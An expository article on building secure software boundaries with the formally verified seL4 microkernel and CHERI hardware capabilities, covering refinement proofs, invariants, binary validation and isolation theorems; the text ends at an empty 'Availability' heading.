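# Verified kernels and hardware capabilities as a basis for secure boundaries: seL4, CHERI and Arm Morello

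## What a defensible boundary in software is

A defensible boundary in software is a barrier between components that holds even when the component on one side is hostile. A car needs one between its entertainment system and its brakes, and a phone needs one between a downloaded game and a banking app. Nearly every computer has barriers meant to do this, but attackers regularly get through them, usually because the software that maintains the barrier contains a mistake. Two long-running research efforts have tried to remove that weakness, one through the operating system and the other through the processor.

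seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and separates all other programs, and it consists of only about 10,000 lines of code. According to one of its creators, Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, it became in 2009 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its source code does what its specification prescribes.

CHERI is a joint project of the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. It changes the processor so that programs reach memory through what *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) calls unforgeable tokens of authority, instead of plain numerical addresses. The chip designer Arm built Morello, an experimental processor and board with this extension, and the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge reports that commercial systems have followed.

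### How a kernel keeps programs apart

A processor has at least two modes. In kernel mode, code can use every instruction and reach every device and every byte of memory. Ordinary applications run only in user mode, which restricts this access, so they have to call the operating system to read a file or send a message over the network.

Memory translation separates one program from another. A program in user mode uses only virtual addresses, and a circuit in the processor converts each one into a physical address by looking it up in a page table that the kernel has filled in for that program. Two programs can both read virtual address 4096 and get different data, because their tables map it to different physical addresses. If the table has no entry for an address, or the entry allows only reading and the program tries to write, the processor stops the access and hands control to the kernel.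 A program therefore has no address for another program's private memory. The kernel protects itself from user programs in the same way.

Page tables are data in memory, though, and kernel code can write to them. Suppose a network driver inside the kernel copies an incoming packet into a buffer without checking its length. An attacker who sends an overlong packet may overwrite the kernel data next to the buffer and, with some skill, get the processor to run their own instructions in kernel mode. The attacker can then edit any page table and read or change any program's memory. A bug in a driver is enough, even if the driver plays no part in managing memory, because everything in the kernel runs with the same privilege.

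Mainstream kernels have many places where such a bug could occur. Linux has on the order of 20 million lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would give 20,000 to 60,000 bugs for a kernel of that size. Allowing for some improvement in code quality over the past 20 years, he still estimates thousands. Most bugs are of no use to an attacker, so these counts are a poor measure of how easy a given machine is to break into. A public vulnerability list gives a more relevant figure, about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

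The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, whether or not there is good reason to trust it. In a Linux system, it includes the whole kernel, with its file systems, network code and drivers. A microkernel keeps the privileged part as small as possible and moves those services into user mode, where each runs as a separate program with its own page table. An attacker who takes over the network driver then controls only that driver.

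Heiser cites his own group's study of known Linux compromises rated critical. The group estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. This is a counterfactual judgement by people who build microkernels, and even so it leaves about one in six critical. Heiser also concedes that a small kernel alone doesn't guarantee security, since researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in systems built on the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

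### Access lists and capabilities

Programs have to exchange data, so a boundary between them needs openings and a way to control what passes through. For example, a user, Alice, may want to sort an array of numbers with a program that a stranger wrote.

Linux and Windows use access lists to decide which files a program may use. Each file has a record of which users may do what with it; in Linux this is a set of mode bits for the file's owner, the owner's group and everyone else. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel checks the record against the user the program runs as. The sorting program runs as Alice, so it can read her letters and delete her photographs, just as she can. Mode bits cannot express a rule such as "this program may touch this array and nothing else". To get that effect, Linux users put the program into a container or a similar enclosure, which Heiser calls a hack.

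A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. In a capability system, the sorting program starts with only the capabilities its caller gives it, and Alice gives it one, which allows it to read and write the array. The program can still put the numbers in the wrong order or never finish, but it can't open her letters because that requires a capability it doesn't have. In seL4, a program makes every system call by invoking a capability, and the kernel aborts the operation if that capability doesn't authorise it.

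All of this depends on the word "unforgeable". A program that could make up the bits of a capability could grant itself anything. seL4 prevents this by keeping capabilities in kernel memory, which user programs cannot write. CHERI lets programs hold capabilities in their own memory and relies on the hardware to tell real ones from fakes. The idea is older than both: Watson and colleagues acknowledge a debt to the CAP computer, which Cambridge researchers built in the 1970s. (Linux has a feature with the name "capabilities" too, but it is a coarse set of privileges tied to system calls and works more like an access list.)

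Capabilities also prevent a user from tricking a well-behaved program into misusing its rights. Suppose the sorting program writes an entry in a system log that ordinary users may not touch, and the administrator has given it extra rights for that purpose. Alice, now malicious, tells it to put its sorted output in the system's password file. The kernel checks whether the sorting program may write there, finds that it may, and lets it overwrite the file. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, and Heiser illustrates it with a compiler. The program acted for Alice but used its own rights, because a file name identifies a file without granting permission to write to it. With capabilities, Alice would have to supply a write capability for the output file, and she has none for the password file. The program would use its own, separate capability for the log.

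The holder of a capability can pass it on, or pass on a weaker, read-only copy, and in seL4 can later revoke what was passed on. But a capability, like a key, works for whoever holds it, and a con artist can trick someone into giving it up as easily as a password. Access lists make it easier to establish who was responsible for damage because they are built around identities.

### Authority

A component's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other components, with the capabilities it holds. If the sorting program also has a capability to send messages to a print service, it can cause printing without a capability for the printer. If the print service accepts file names and prints any file it can open, the sorting program can also have Alice's letters printed without holding any right to them. A component's authority therefore depends on how other components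 behave as well as on the capabilities it holds. An engineer who wants a safe upper limit on that authority has to follow the chain of channels and assume the worst of every component along it that nobody has checked.

The principle of least authority is to give each component only the authority its job requires. A table can show the benefit, with a row for each component, a column for each valuable resource, and a mark wherever that component could damage that resource. Giving a component fewer capabilities removes marks from its row, and checking it thoroughly enough to rule out misbehaviour removes the whole row. Engineers usually have to combine the two methods, because checking a large program that thoroughly is rarely practical, though it may be feasible for a small program that guards the only channel to a resource.

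### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Capabilities help only if the kernel that checks them has no exploitable bug, and testing cannot settle that. Consider the sorting program again, and only lists of ten 32-bit numbers. There are $2^{320}$ such lists, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a tester can try a negligible fraction of them. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code. Suppose the program works by taking the numbers one at a time and inserting each at its proper place in a list that is already in order. It is enough to prove two facts:

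- An empty list is in order.
- Inserting one number in this way into an ordered list gives an ordered list with exactly that number added.

The program is right for lists of every length, by induction. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to a mathematical model of a system, to show that the model has a stated property in every case.

Proofs about real software can have thousands of tedious cases, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step and helps people or machines write the proof. The seL4 team uses one called Isabelle/HOL. A user or an automatic search procedure proposes a step, and a small core of the assistant accepts it only if it follows from the axioms of the logic and what the core has already accepted. A bug in the search procedure can waste time, but it cannot make the core accept a false theorem. Anyone relying on the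 proof must still trust the core, which is a few tens of thousands of lines long and has checked a great many other proofs. A separate small program can recheck the result.

The specification states the property to be proved, and people can still write the specification wrongly. If it defines sorting only as "the output is in order", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The second fact above rules this out by also requiring that no number go missing. A kernel's specification is far longer, and such gaps are harder to spot. The seL4 developers therefore also proved that the specification itself has certain security properties, because those properties are shorter and easier for people to judge.

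A verification result always has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". Heiser gives the main assumptions for seL4 as hardware that behaves as expected, a specification that means what people think it means, and a correct proof checker, which worries him least. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the seL4 Foundation, gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The theorem is still true, but its predictions no longer apply to that machine. Stating the assumptions also shows where the remaining effort should go. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on seL4 in an autonomous helicopter, recommends concentrating testing and review on the assumptions and on the critical code that has no proof.

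Experience so far is consistent with this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof of 2009. Over the same period, developers did find small defects in the parts the proof took for granted, including the boot code and assumptions about the hardware. The foundation is reporting on its own product, but there is outside evidence on CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. A team spent about six CPU-years testing it, and as of early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could find no wrongly compiled code.

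### Physical walls and digital walls

In their book *Gaming the Future* (2022), Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann argue that boundaries in software can be better than any in the physical world. A strong enough force can break any wall, they write, but in the digital realm "perfect boundaries are cheap and plentiful". An attacker across a network can only send bits, so if no sequence of bits can get through a boundary, neither more attempts nor a cleverer attacker will succeed. Their examples are the separation of programs by page tables, programming languages that prevent stray memory accesses, and modern cryptography, though they say only that cryptography seems close enough to perfect. They are right to be cautious about it, because someone with enough computing power could guess a key.

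They also argue that a better lock deters burglars because a burglar has to spend time on each house, whereas an attack program that works can be used on another million machines with almost no extra effort. Effort is therefore better spent on a boundary with no way through than on one that is merely stronger. They say so much software is insecure, despite its excellent raw material, because components must cooperate and programmers cut openings in the boundaries without a sound scheme for what may pass. They favour capabilities as that scheme and base a strategy for replacing insecure infrastructure on them.

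The three authors acknowledge that people might build a "perfect" system but could never be certain they had done so, because a proof only raises confidence. A boundary is "cheap" to copy, but creating one can take years of work. By Heiser's count, the first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C.

The larger difficulty is the hardware. A page-table entry is a pattern of electric charge, and an attacker can heat or irradiate the circuit that checks it, or tamper with that circuit before it leaves the factory. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept that seL4's proof assumes honestly made hardware and that nobody can be sure of it. Software alone can also break the boundary. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses its own memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells it has no right to write. Whether digital boundaries can be perfect in practice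 therefore depends on how closely a real processor can match the one in the proofs, which is still an open question.

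## How seL4's code was proved correct

### What seL4 provides

seL4 gives programs a few mechanisms for sharing a machine and leaves nearly every decision about their use to those programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a version with six system calls. Five of them work only through a capability that the caller holds, and the sixth lets a thread give up the processor. Programs use these calls to act on a small set of kernel objects:

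- A thread is one running sequence of instructions. The kernel keeps its saved registers and its state in a thread control block.
- An address space is a set of page tables. Programs fill it by mapping frames, which are pages of physical memory, to virtual addresses.
- An endpoint is a meeting point for messages. The kernel passes a message on when both sender and receiver are ready, and never stores it in between. A capability for sending can carry a badge, a number that the receiver sees and the sender cannot change, so a server can tell its clients apart.
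- A CNode is a table in kernel memory with slots for capabilities.
- Untyped memory is free memory. A program with a capability to it can "retype" it into any of the other objects.

After booting, the kernel keeps only the memory for its own fixed data and gives the first user program capabilities to the rest, so it has no spare pool of its own. To create a thread, a program must retype some of its own untyped memory into a thread control block, so a hostile program cannot use up the kernel's memory. This also makes the proof smaller, because the proof has to cover the retyping mechanism but not a policy for how much memory each program gets.

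seL4 has no file system, no network code and no device driver except one for the timer. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Programs in user mode have to supply the rest, and the kernel's proof does not cover them.

The designers also structured the kernel to make a proof feasible. Most calls begin with a checking phase, which confirms the caller's authority and changes nothing, and end with an execution phase, which cannot fail. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and handles one call at a time, checking for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. This can delay its response to interrupts. In 2014 the shortest response time the team could guarantee was 481 microseconds on a 532 MHz processor, which they considered tolerable for many real-time systems but not all.

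### Four descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects four descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of Isabelle in 2009, defines what every call does and what a program sees when a call fails, but not how the kernel implements this. It uses sets, trees and functions, and it leaves some choices open. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.

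The executable specification describes how the kernel does its work. For example, its scheduler searches queues in order of priority and runs threads of equal priority in turn. The developers wrote it in Haskell, a functional programming language, and connected it to a hardware simulator so they could run real user programs on the design before the kernel existed. A tool then translated the Haskell program into Isabelle definitions. A mistake in that translation could not undermine the result, because the proof is about the Isabelle definitions and does not depend on the Haskell program.

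The team rewrote the kernel in C by hand because Haskell programs need a large body of supporting code, much bigger than seL4, which pauses the program at unpredictable times to reclaim memory. To reason about C, the team defined the meaning of a large subset of the language in Isabelle, starting with a model of memory as a function from addresses to bytes. The kernel's programmers had to avoid a few C features, such as calling functions through pointers. The fourth description is the binary, the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

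### Refinement

A concrete system $C$ refines a more abstract specification $A$ when every behaviour of $C$ is also a behaviour of $A$. A behaviour here is a sequence of states that user programs can observe.

Nobody can compare infinitely many sequences one at a time, so the team used forward simulation, which compares single steps. It starts with a relation $R(\sigma, s)$, meaning that the concrete state $s$ correctly represents the abstract state $\sigma$. The proof must then establish, for every step,

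$$R(\sigma, s) \;\wedge\; s \to_C s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists \sigma'.\;\; \sigma \to_A \sigma' \;\wedge\; R(\sigma', s').$$

In words, if $s$ represents $\sigma$ and the concrete system can move from $s$ to $s'$, then the abstract system can move from $\sigma$ to some state that $s'$ represents. If the two systems also start in states related by $R$, then by induction on the number of steps, the abstract system can match a concrete run of any length.

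Every step the C code takes must match a step in the abstract specification, but the code need not implement every choice the specification allows. For example, the C scheduler can always choose the thread with the highest priority, even though the abstract scheduler could choose any thread.

For seL4, one step is a complete kernel call or a stretch of user code. The model lets user code change any memory it can access in any way, so the theorem holds even for malicious programs. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

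### One call, step by step

Suppose a program has a capability to read and write a frame $f$. The capability is in slot $a$, and the program wants a read-only copy in the empty slot $b$, to give to another program. (This is a simplified version of the real call.)

In the abstract specification, a function $caps$ gives the content of every slot, and a tree records which capability came from which. A successful call leads to a state in which

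$$caps'(b) = (f,\ \{read, write\} \cap \{read\}) = (f,\ \{read\}),$$

slot $b$ is a child of slot $a$ in the tree, and nothing else has changed. The new rights are the intersection of the rights the program has and the rights it asks for, so no request can add a right.

The executable specification splits the work into the two phases. It first checks that $a$ holds a capability and that $b$ is empty, and returns an error if either check fails. Then it fills $b$ and updates the tree. At this level the tree is a doubly linked list, with each capability's descendants directly after it. Slot $b$ gets pointers back to $a$ and forward to whatever used to follow $a$, and those two neighbours get pointers to $b$.

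The C code stores each capability as fields packed into 64 bits. A small tool generated the C functions that pack and unpack these fields, along with proofs that the functions are correct.

The relation $R$ between the abstract specification and the C code combines the relations from the two stages. It holds if unpacking the bits in every slot gives the capability that $caps$ assigns to that slot, and if reading the linked list in order gives back the tree. The proof assumes that $R$ holds before the call and shows that it holds again after the C code's writes. If a programmer forgot to check that $b$ was empty, the C code would overwrite a capability that was still in the list. The abstract specification only returns an error in that situation, so none of its steps would match the overwrite, and nobody could complete the proof.

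### Invariants

The proof must also show that writing to slot $b$ leaves every other slot unchanged. This requires that no two slots overlap in memory. That property is an invariant, meaning that it holds in every state the kernel can reach. Engineers prove an invariant by showing that it holds in the initial state and that every kernel operation preserves it.

The team proved more than 150 invariants. Many are easy to state: no kernel object lies at address 0, every pointer the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type, and the back links in every list are correct. The hardest concern how seL4 itself works, and many of these exist because of deletion and retyping.

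Suppose a program deletes a thread and retypes its memory into a frame that the program can write. If any pointer to the old thread control block survived, the program could put its own values where the kernel expects trustworthy data. Searching all of memory for such pointers would be slow. The kernel makes only a local check, that the untyped capability for the region has no children in the derivation tree. Three invariants, slightly simplified here, make this enough:

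1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside an untyped region is a descendant of the capability for that region.
3. If object $x$ refers to object $y$, then $y$ contains a reference that leads back to $x$.

If the untyped capability has no children, then by (2) no capability to anything in the region exists, and by (1) the objects there contain no references. By (3), any object elsewhere that referred to them would need a reference back from them, so no such object exists and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

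Comparing one pointer is safe only because these invariants hold throughout the kernel, so every operation must preserve them, even those unrelated to memory management. Proving the invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement stage, and proving the step-by-step correspondence took the other 20%.

Some changes to verified code require a lot of new proof work. After finishing the first stage of the proof, the team added reply capabilities, which the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after a single use. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but creating and deleting these capabilities broke many existing invariants, and repairing the proof took about one person-year. Small local optimisations took much less work. One took a day to write and two or three days to verify.

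### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof extended only to the C code. It assumed that GCC, a widely used compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, translated the kernel correctly and implemented the same semantics for C as the Isabelle model.

The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed because its instructions to the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, relied on peculiarities of GCC. That was easy to fix, but as the team understood it, CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that strictly follow the C standard. Kernels deliberately break the standard in places, for instance when page-table code turns an integer into a pointer.

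They therefore left the compiler alone and checked its output, a method known as translation validation. It works on one function at a time:

1. A model of the ARM instruction set, which researchers had compared extensively with real chips, gives a meaning to every instruction in the binary. The model is written for HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to Isabelle/HOL.
2. A decompiler in HOL4 converts the machine code of each function into a mathematical function and proves that the conversion is right.
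3. A further program translates this function, and the Isabelle version of the corresponding C function, into a common language of graphs that show the flow of control.
4. Automatic solvers try to prove that the machine-code graph does only what the C graph allows. For a loop, the tool looks for points at which the two executions line up and proves by induction that they stay in step.

This argument does not depend on how the binary was produced. If GCC mistranslates a function in a way that matters, step 4 fails for that function. Bugs in GCC that do not affect this binary are irrelevant. The Isabelle model of C no longer has to agree with the C standard, because it is now only an intermediate description between the specification and the binary. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the compiler and the model of C have the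 same defect. The check would then succeed, and the rest of the proof would take the odd behaviour into account and show that it still satisfies the specification.

By 2014 the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that operate the hardware directly, provided GCC compiled the code at a low level of optimisation. Compiling at that level typically made system calls take 15–25% longer. At the higher level that developers normally used, 214 of 266 functions passed. Of the other 52, 38 were hardware functions or contained code from them, one had a nested loop, and 13 failed because of shortcomings in the checking tool. The team found no compiler errors, only small differences between how GCC handled C and how they interpreted it, none of which led to wrong behaviour.

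### What still needs trust

Isabelle's small core checks every step of the proof, from the abstract specification to the C code. The team defined C and programs within Isabelle's existing logic and proved the rules for reasoning about them. They avoided adding axioms about either because one false axiom would allow a proof of anything.

The binary check gives weaker assurance because Isabelle's core did not recheck the answers from its solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. These are SMT solvers, programs that decide automatically whether formulas about numbers, bits and arrays can be true. Z3 runs first, with a short time limit, and SONOLAR handles only what Z3 cannot settle, so the two do not check each other. The seL4 Foundation accepts that they offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. Still, a solver bug would do harm only if it hid an error the compiler had made in seL4, which is a much smaller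 risk than relying on the whole compiler and linker.

According to the foundation, the proof does not cover about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, or the management of the processor's caches. The developers review these parts by hand. The proof also assumes that devices with direct memory access (DMA), which read and write memory without going through the processor, do not overwrite the kernel. The kernel's own use of virtual memory is a less obvious gap. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The team proved a set of conditions meant to guarantee this, but Isabelle cannot check whether the set is complete, and the foundation acknowledges that human error is possible here.

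### Effort and size

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse and 11 went into seL4 itself, which is why both 11 and 20 appear in print as the effort the proof took. The first refinement stage took 8 of the 11 person-years and the second took 3. The binary check later added about 2 person-years.

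The team expected that proving a similar kernel correct with the same methods would take only 6 person-years, or 8 including development of the kernel. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for ordinary software of that size. For seL4 itself, the team estimated that the cost was about five times that of good conventional engineering. These figures are for human experts working without AI.

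Published sizes vary because the kernel and its proofs kept growing and because people count different things:

- In September 2009, Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009), in *Experience Report*, gave 8,700 lines of C and more than 150,000 lines of proof script.
- In October 2009, Heiser and his co-authors gave the same amount of C and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which included frameworks, libraries and generated proofs. The two refinement stages accounted for about 165,000.
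- In 2014, Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, by then including security properties.
- In 2017, the total was over 600,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C.
- In 2026, Heiser put the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proofs at well over a million.

Larger kernels would probably need disproportionately more proof. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues examined six bodies of proof, four of them from seL4, and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of definitions it involves. A statement twice as large would therefore need a proof about four times as long. The fit was good only after they left out definitions that a proof never used, and a wider study of about 200 collections of proofs found the pattern in only about 50. Most of those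 50 were about software, however, so the result is still a reason to keep a kernel small if it is to be verified.

### Defects that the proof exposed

The first refinement stage led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half corrected bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on input from user programs and side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation.

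Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to Intel processors had revealed 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, most of the kernel tested for 0xFF, the value the interrupt controller uses to signal "no interrupt", but one place tested for zero. Many of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

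The comparison of 144 with 16 is weak evidence about thorough testing, because a few student projects and a port are not a systematic search for bugs. Better evidence comes from a later case, an optimised path for short messages that the team had already measured and published figures for. When one engineer verified the path's 287 lines of C over about five person-months, the proof exposed a small number of defects in rare cases. The repairs added checks that slowed a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further optimisation reduced that to 227.

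### What functional correctness excludes

Functional correctness covers everything the specification describes, so whole classes of ordinary programming error cannot occur in the verified code if the assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists several of them:

- buffer overflows, such as the one in the network driver described earlier
- use of null pointers, or of pointers to the wrong type of data
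- memory that the kernel never gives back, or gives back while something still uses it
- arithmetic overflow and division by zero
- operations whose result the C language leaves undefined

The proof also shows that every kernel call finishes, so no program can make the kernel loop forever. These guarantees apply only to verified configurations of the kernel.

### A correct kernel can still be insecure

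A proof of functional correctness does not show that the specification is good. If the abstract specification of the copy call gave a new capability whatever rights the program asked for, without intersecting them with the original capability's rights, C code that did the same would refine it. That code would have no buffer overflows or endless loops, but any program could use it to turn a read-only capability into one that allows writing.

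The team ran into milder versions of this problem when they later tried to prove that seL4 prevents information from leaking between programs. They found many channels for such leaks, some of which surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. In every case, the specification allowed what the C code did.

Scheduling shows how this can happen. The abstract specification let the scheduler pick any ready thread. A scheduler that picked one thread when a secret bit was 1 and another when it was 0 would satisfy the specification, and other programs could learn the bit by watching which thread ran. The real scheduler did not do this, but its decisions did open a channel between programs that were meant to be separate. Closing the channel took less than two person-months. Removing the choices left open in the specification and updating the existing proofs to match took another 18.5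 person-months.

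## What seL4's isolation theorems say

For a secure boundary, the most important question about seL4 is whether one program can damage or spy on another. Researchers have answered it with theorems about four properties. Authority confinement limits how rights can spread, integrity limits what a component can change, confidentiality limits what it can learn, and availability protects its access to resources. The proofs are about seL4's abstract specification, and the refinement proof of functional correctness extends the results to the C code.

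### A network component and a key store

Suppose a machine receives encrypted messages from the internet and shows them to an operator. A network component, N, contains the driver and the protocol code. It is large and exposed, so the designers assume that an attacker controls it. A key store, K, holds the secret keys, decrypts each message and displays it. Messages have to travel from N to K, but nothing should travel from K to N.

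The channel consists of a mailbox and a notification object. The mailbox is a page of memory that N owns, where it puts incoming messages, and K has a capability to read it. K owns the notification object, and N has a capability to signal it, which lets N alert K and carry on without waiting. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) uses the same arrangement as its example of one-way communication.

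A running system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many to list in a readable security policy. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) therefore labels every object, usually with the name of the component it belongs to, and reduces the many kinds of authority to seven. Read, Write, Send and Receive have their usual meanings. Grant lets a sender pass capabilities along with a message, and Reset lets the holder evict threads that are waiting at an endpoint. The seventh, Everything, covers any other kind of authority, and the proof treats it as complete control over the target.

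An access policy is a set of permitted triples: a label, a kind of authority, and the label it applies to. For the example, the policy is:

| Component | Permitted authority over N's objects | Permitted authority over K's objects |
|---|---|---|
| N | all seven kinds | Send, Reset |
| K | Read | all seven kinds |

Reset is in the table because every capability to an endpoint confers it, and notification objects count as endpoints in the proof. The policy is an upper limit, and the actual system can allow much less. For example, this policy would let K read any of N's pages. A designer who wanted a tighter limit could give the mailbox its own label.

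### Authority confinement

Let $A(s)$ be the set of all authorities present in the kernel state $s$, written as triples of a holder, a kind of authority and a target. Let $\alpha$ replace each holder and target by its label. A state respects the policy $P$ if $\alpha(A(s)) \subseteq P$. The theorem, slightly simplified, is

$$\alpha(A(s)) \subseteq P \;\wedge\; s \to_u s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \alpha(A(s')) \subseteq P,$$

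where $s \to_u s'$ means that the kernel handles one call or interrupt while a thread with label $u$ is running, and this takes it from $s$ to $s'$. By induction, a system that starts within the policy stays within it, whatever calls its components make.

$A(s)$ has to include more than the capabilities a component holds. A page table entry also gives access to memory. A thread that has started to send a message and is waiting for the receiver can still complete the transfer if it loses the capability, because the kernel, for speed, does not check the capability again. A component that holds the parent of another component's capability can revoke that capability, and this counts as Everything. In the example, K's capability to the mailbox therefore must not descend from one that N holds.

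The theorem applies only to policies that are well-formed for the running component $u$. The main requirements are:

- $u$ has Everything authority over no label except its own.
- $u$ has every kind of authority over its own label.
- If one component can send capabilities to another through a Grant channel, each has Everything authority over the other. Together with the first rule, this means that they must share a label.

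The rule about Grant looks harsh, but a sender that puts a capability into another component's table can later revoke it, which gives the sender some control over the receiver. Sewell and colleagues thought a receiver might be able to partition its table to make this safe, but they knew of no use that justified the added complexity. (A further rule covers interrupts. They can arrive while any component is running, so the policy must allow that component to send the resulting message.)

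The example policy is well-formed for both N and K, and it gives N no Read authority over K. N can therefore never obtain a capability to read the pages that hold the keys. This remains true if the attacker also takes over K and tries to hand N such a capability, because the theorem limits what K can do too.

Comparing each state with a fixed policy made the proof manageable. The team had earlier tried twice to show that seL4 refines the older take-grant model, in which rights spread one step at a time. A single seL4 call corresponds to several of those steps, and capabilities could move or disappear between them, so the steps could not be combined to match the call.

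### Integrity

Authority confinement is about rights, and integrity is about what a component does with them. Write $s(x)$ for the contents of object $x$ in state $s$. In outline, the theorem is

$$\alpha(A(s)) \subseteq P \;\wedge\; s \to_u s' \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall x.\;\; allowed_P\big(u,\, x,\, s(x),\, s'(x)\big).$$

In words, if the state respects the policy when $u$ makes a call, then the policy allows the change that the call makes to each object. Sewell and colleagues define the permitted changes to kernel objects with eight rules. Three of them show the pattern:

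1. $x$ has the label $u$. A component may change its own objects in any way.
2. $s(x) = s'(x)$. Leaving an object alone is always allowed.
3. $x$ is a thread waiting for a message at an endpoint to which $u$ may send. The call may then put the message in the thread's registers and set it running, and may change nothing else about it.

The other rules cover cases such as receiving a message or resetting an endpoint. Similar conditions apply to user memory and to the tree that records which capability came from which.

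Suppose N makes a call, and let $x$ be one of K's page tables. The first rule does not apply because $x$ has K's label, and the third does not apply because a page table is not a thread. That leaves the second rule, so the call does not change the page table. N also cannot change the memory that holds the keys, because it has no Write authority over K. If $x$ is instead K's thread and is waiting for a signal, N can wake it. The relation is transitive, so these limits also hold for any number of calls in a row.

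But N also controls what goes into the mailbox. If K has a bug in the code that reads messages, N can send a message that makes K overwrite its own keys. The integrity theorem doesn't rule this out, because K is changing its own memory. Someone still has to check that K handles hostile input properly, but they can do so without looking at N's code.

Some trusted components need more authority than a well-formed policy allows. Sewell and colleagues discuss a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. An untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. When the operator switches networks, a small router manager destroys that copy and starts a fresh one connected to the other network. The manager has access to both networks, so the theorems don't apply while it runs. An engineer can use the theorems to prove limits on what every other component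 does, prove separately what the manager does, and combine the results for each possible run of the system.

The proofs of authority confinement and integrity took about 10 person-months, far less than the 11 person-years for functional correctness, largely because the team could work on the abstract specification. For example, the C code stores the derivation tree as a linked list, so copying a capability may change a pointer in a neighbouring capability that belongs to another component. Integrity, read literally, is therefore false for the C code. In the abstract specification, the same copy changes only the component's own part of the tree.

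The team found no behaviour that broke integrity during this proof and did not have to change the kernel. In earlier work, they had already removed a few access-control violations, such as those caused by "read-only" thread capabilities, which made little sense.

### Confidentiality

The access policy also limits which memory a component can read. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, points out that this does not guarantee confidentiality, because secrets can leak without being read directly. If the kernel returned a different error code to N depending on one bit of a key in K's memory, N would learn that bit without access to the memory.

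Murray and colleagues ruled out such leaks by proving a form of noninterference. The idea is to compare two runs of the system that differ only in a secret. If an observer sees the same thing in both, it cannot learn the secret. The central condition concerns a single step, in which a component $p$ runs and a component $q$ observes. In simplified form, it is

$$s \sim_q t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{sched} t \;\wedge\; (p \rightsquigarrow q \Rightarrow s \sim_p t) \;\wedge\; s \to_a s' \;\wedge\; t \to_a t' \;\Longrightarrow\; s' \sim_q t'.$$

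The symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ and $t$ are the states of the two runs before the step, and $s'$ and $t'$ are the states after it.
- $a$ is the event that occurs in both, such as a kernel call or an interrupt.
- $s \sim_q t$ means that the two states agree on everything $q$ may read.
- $s \sim_{sched} t$ means that they are at the same point in the schedule, so the same component $p$ runs in both.
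- $p \rightsquigarrow q$ means that the policy allows information to flow from $p$ to $q$.

In the example, the policy allows N $\rightsquigarrow$ K but not K $\rightsquigarrow$ N. When K runs from two states that differ only in K's keys and N observes, the third condition imposes no requirement, because K may not send information to N. N therefore sees no difference after K's step, whatever K did with its keys. When N itself runs, the condition means that what the kernel returns to N can depend only on what N may read, which rules out the telltale error code. Repeating the argument step by step shows that N sees the same thing throughout both runs.

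Researchers call this noninterference intransitive because permission does not automatically extend along a chain. If N may send to K and K may send to a printer, N still cannot send to the printer directly, but its data can get there through K, which can filter it.

Murray and colleagues assume that, once the system has started, all user programs are malicious and work together. The attackers know all the code, including the kernel's, and how the system is set up, but not what the other components hold in memory. The theorem covers leaks through stored data and the order of events, but its model leaves out how long operations take.

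Confidentiality forbids some channels that integrity allows. If the designers had used an ordinary endpoint instead of the mailbox and the notification, N's thread would wait until K received the message, and K could reveal a key one bit at a time by choosing whether to receive. Information would then flow from K to N even though every message went from N to K. While working on the proof, the team also found less obvious channels, such as deleting a capability in one component with effects visible in another. They excluded these by restricting how components may share kernel objects.

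### Availability

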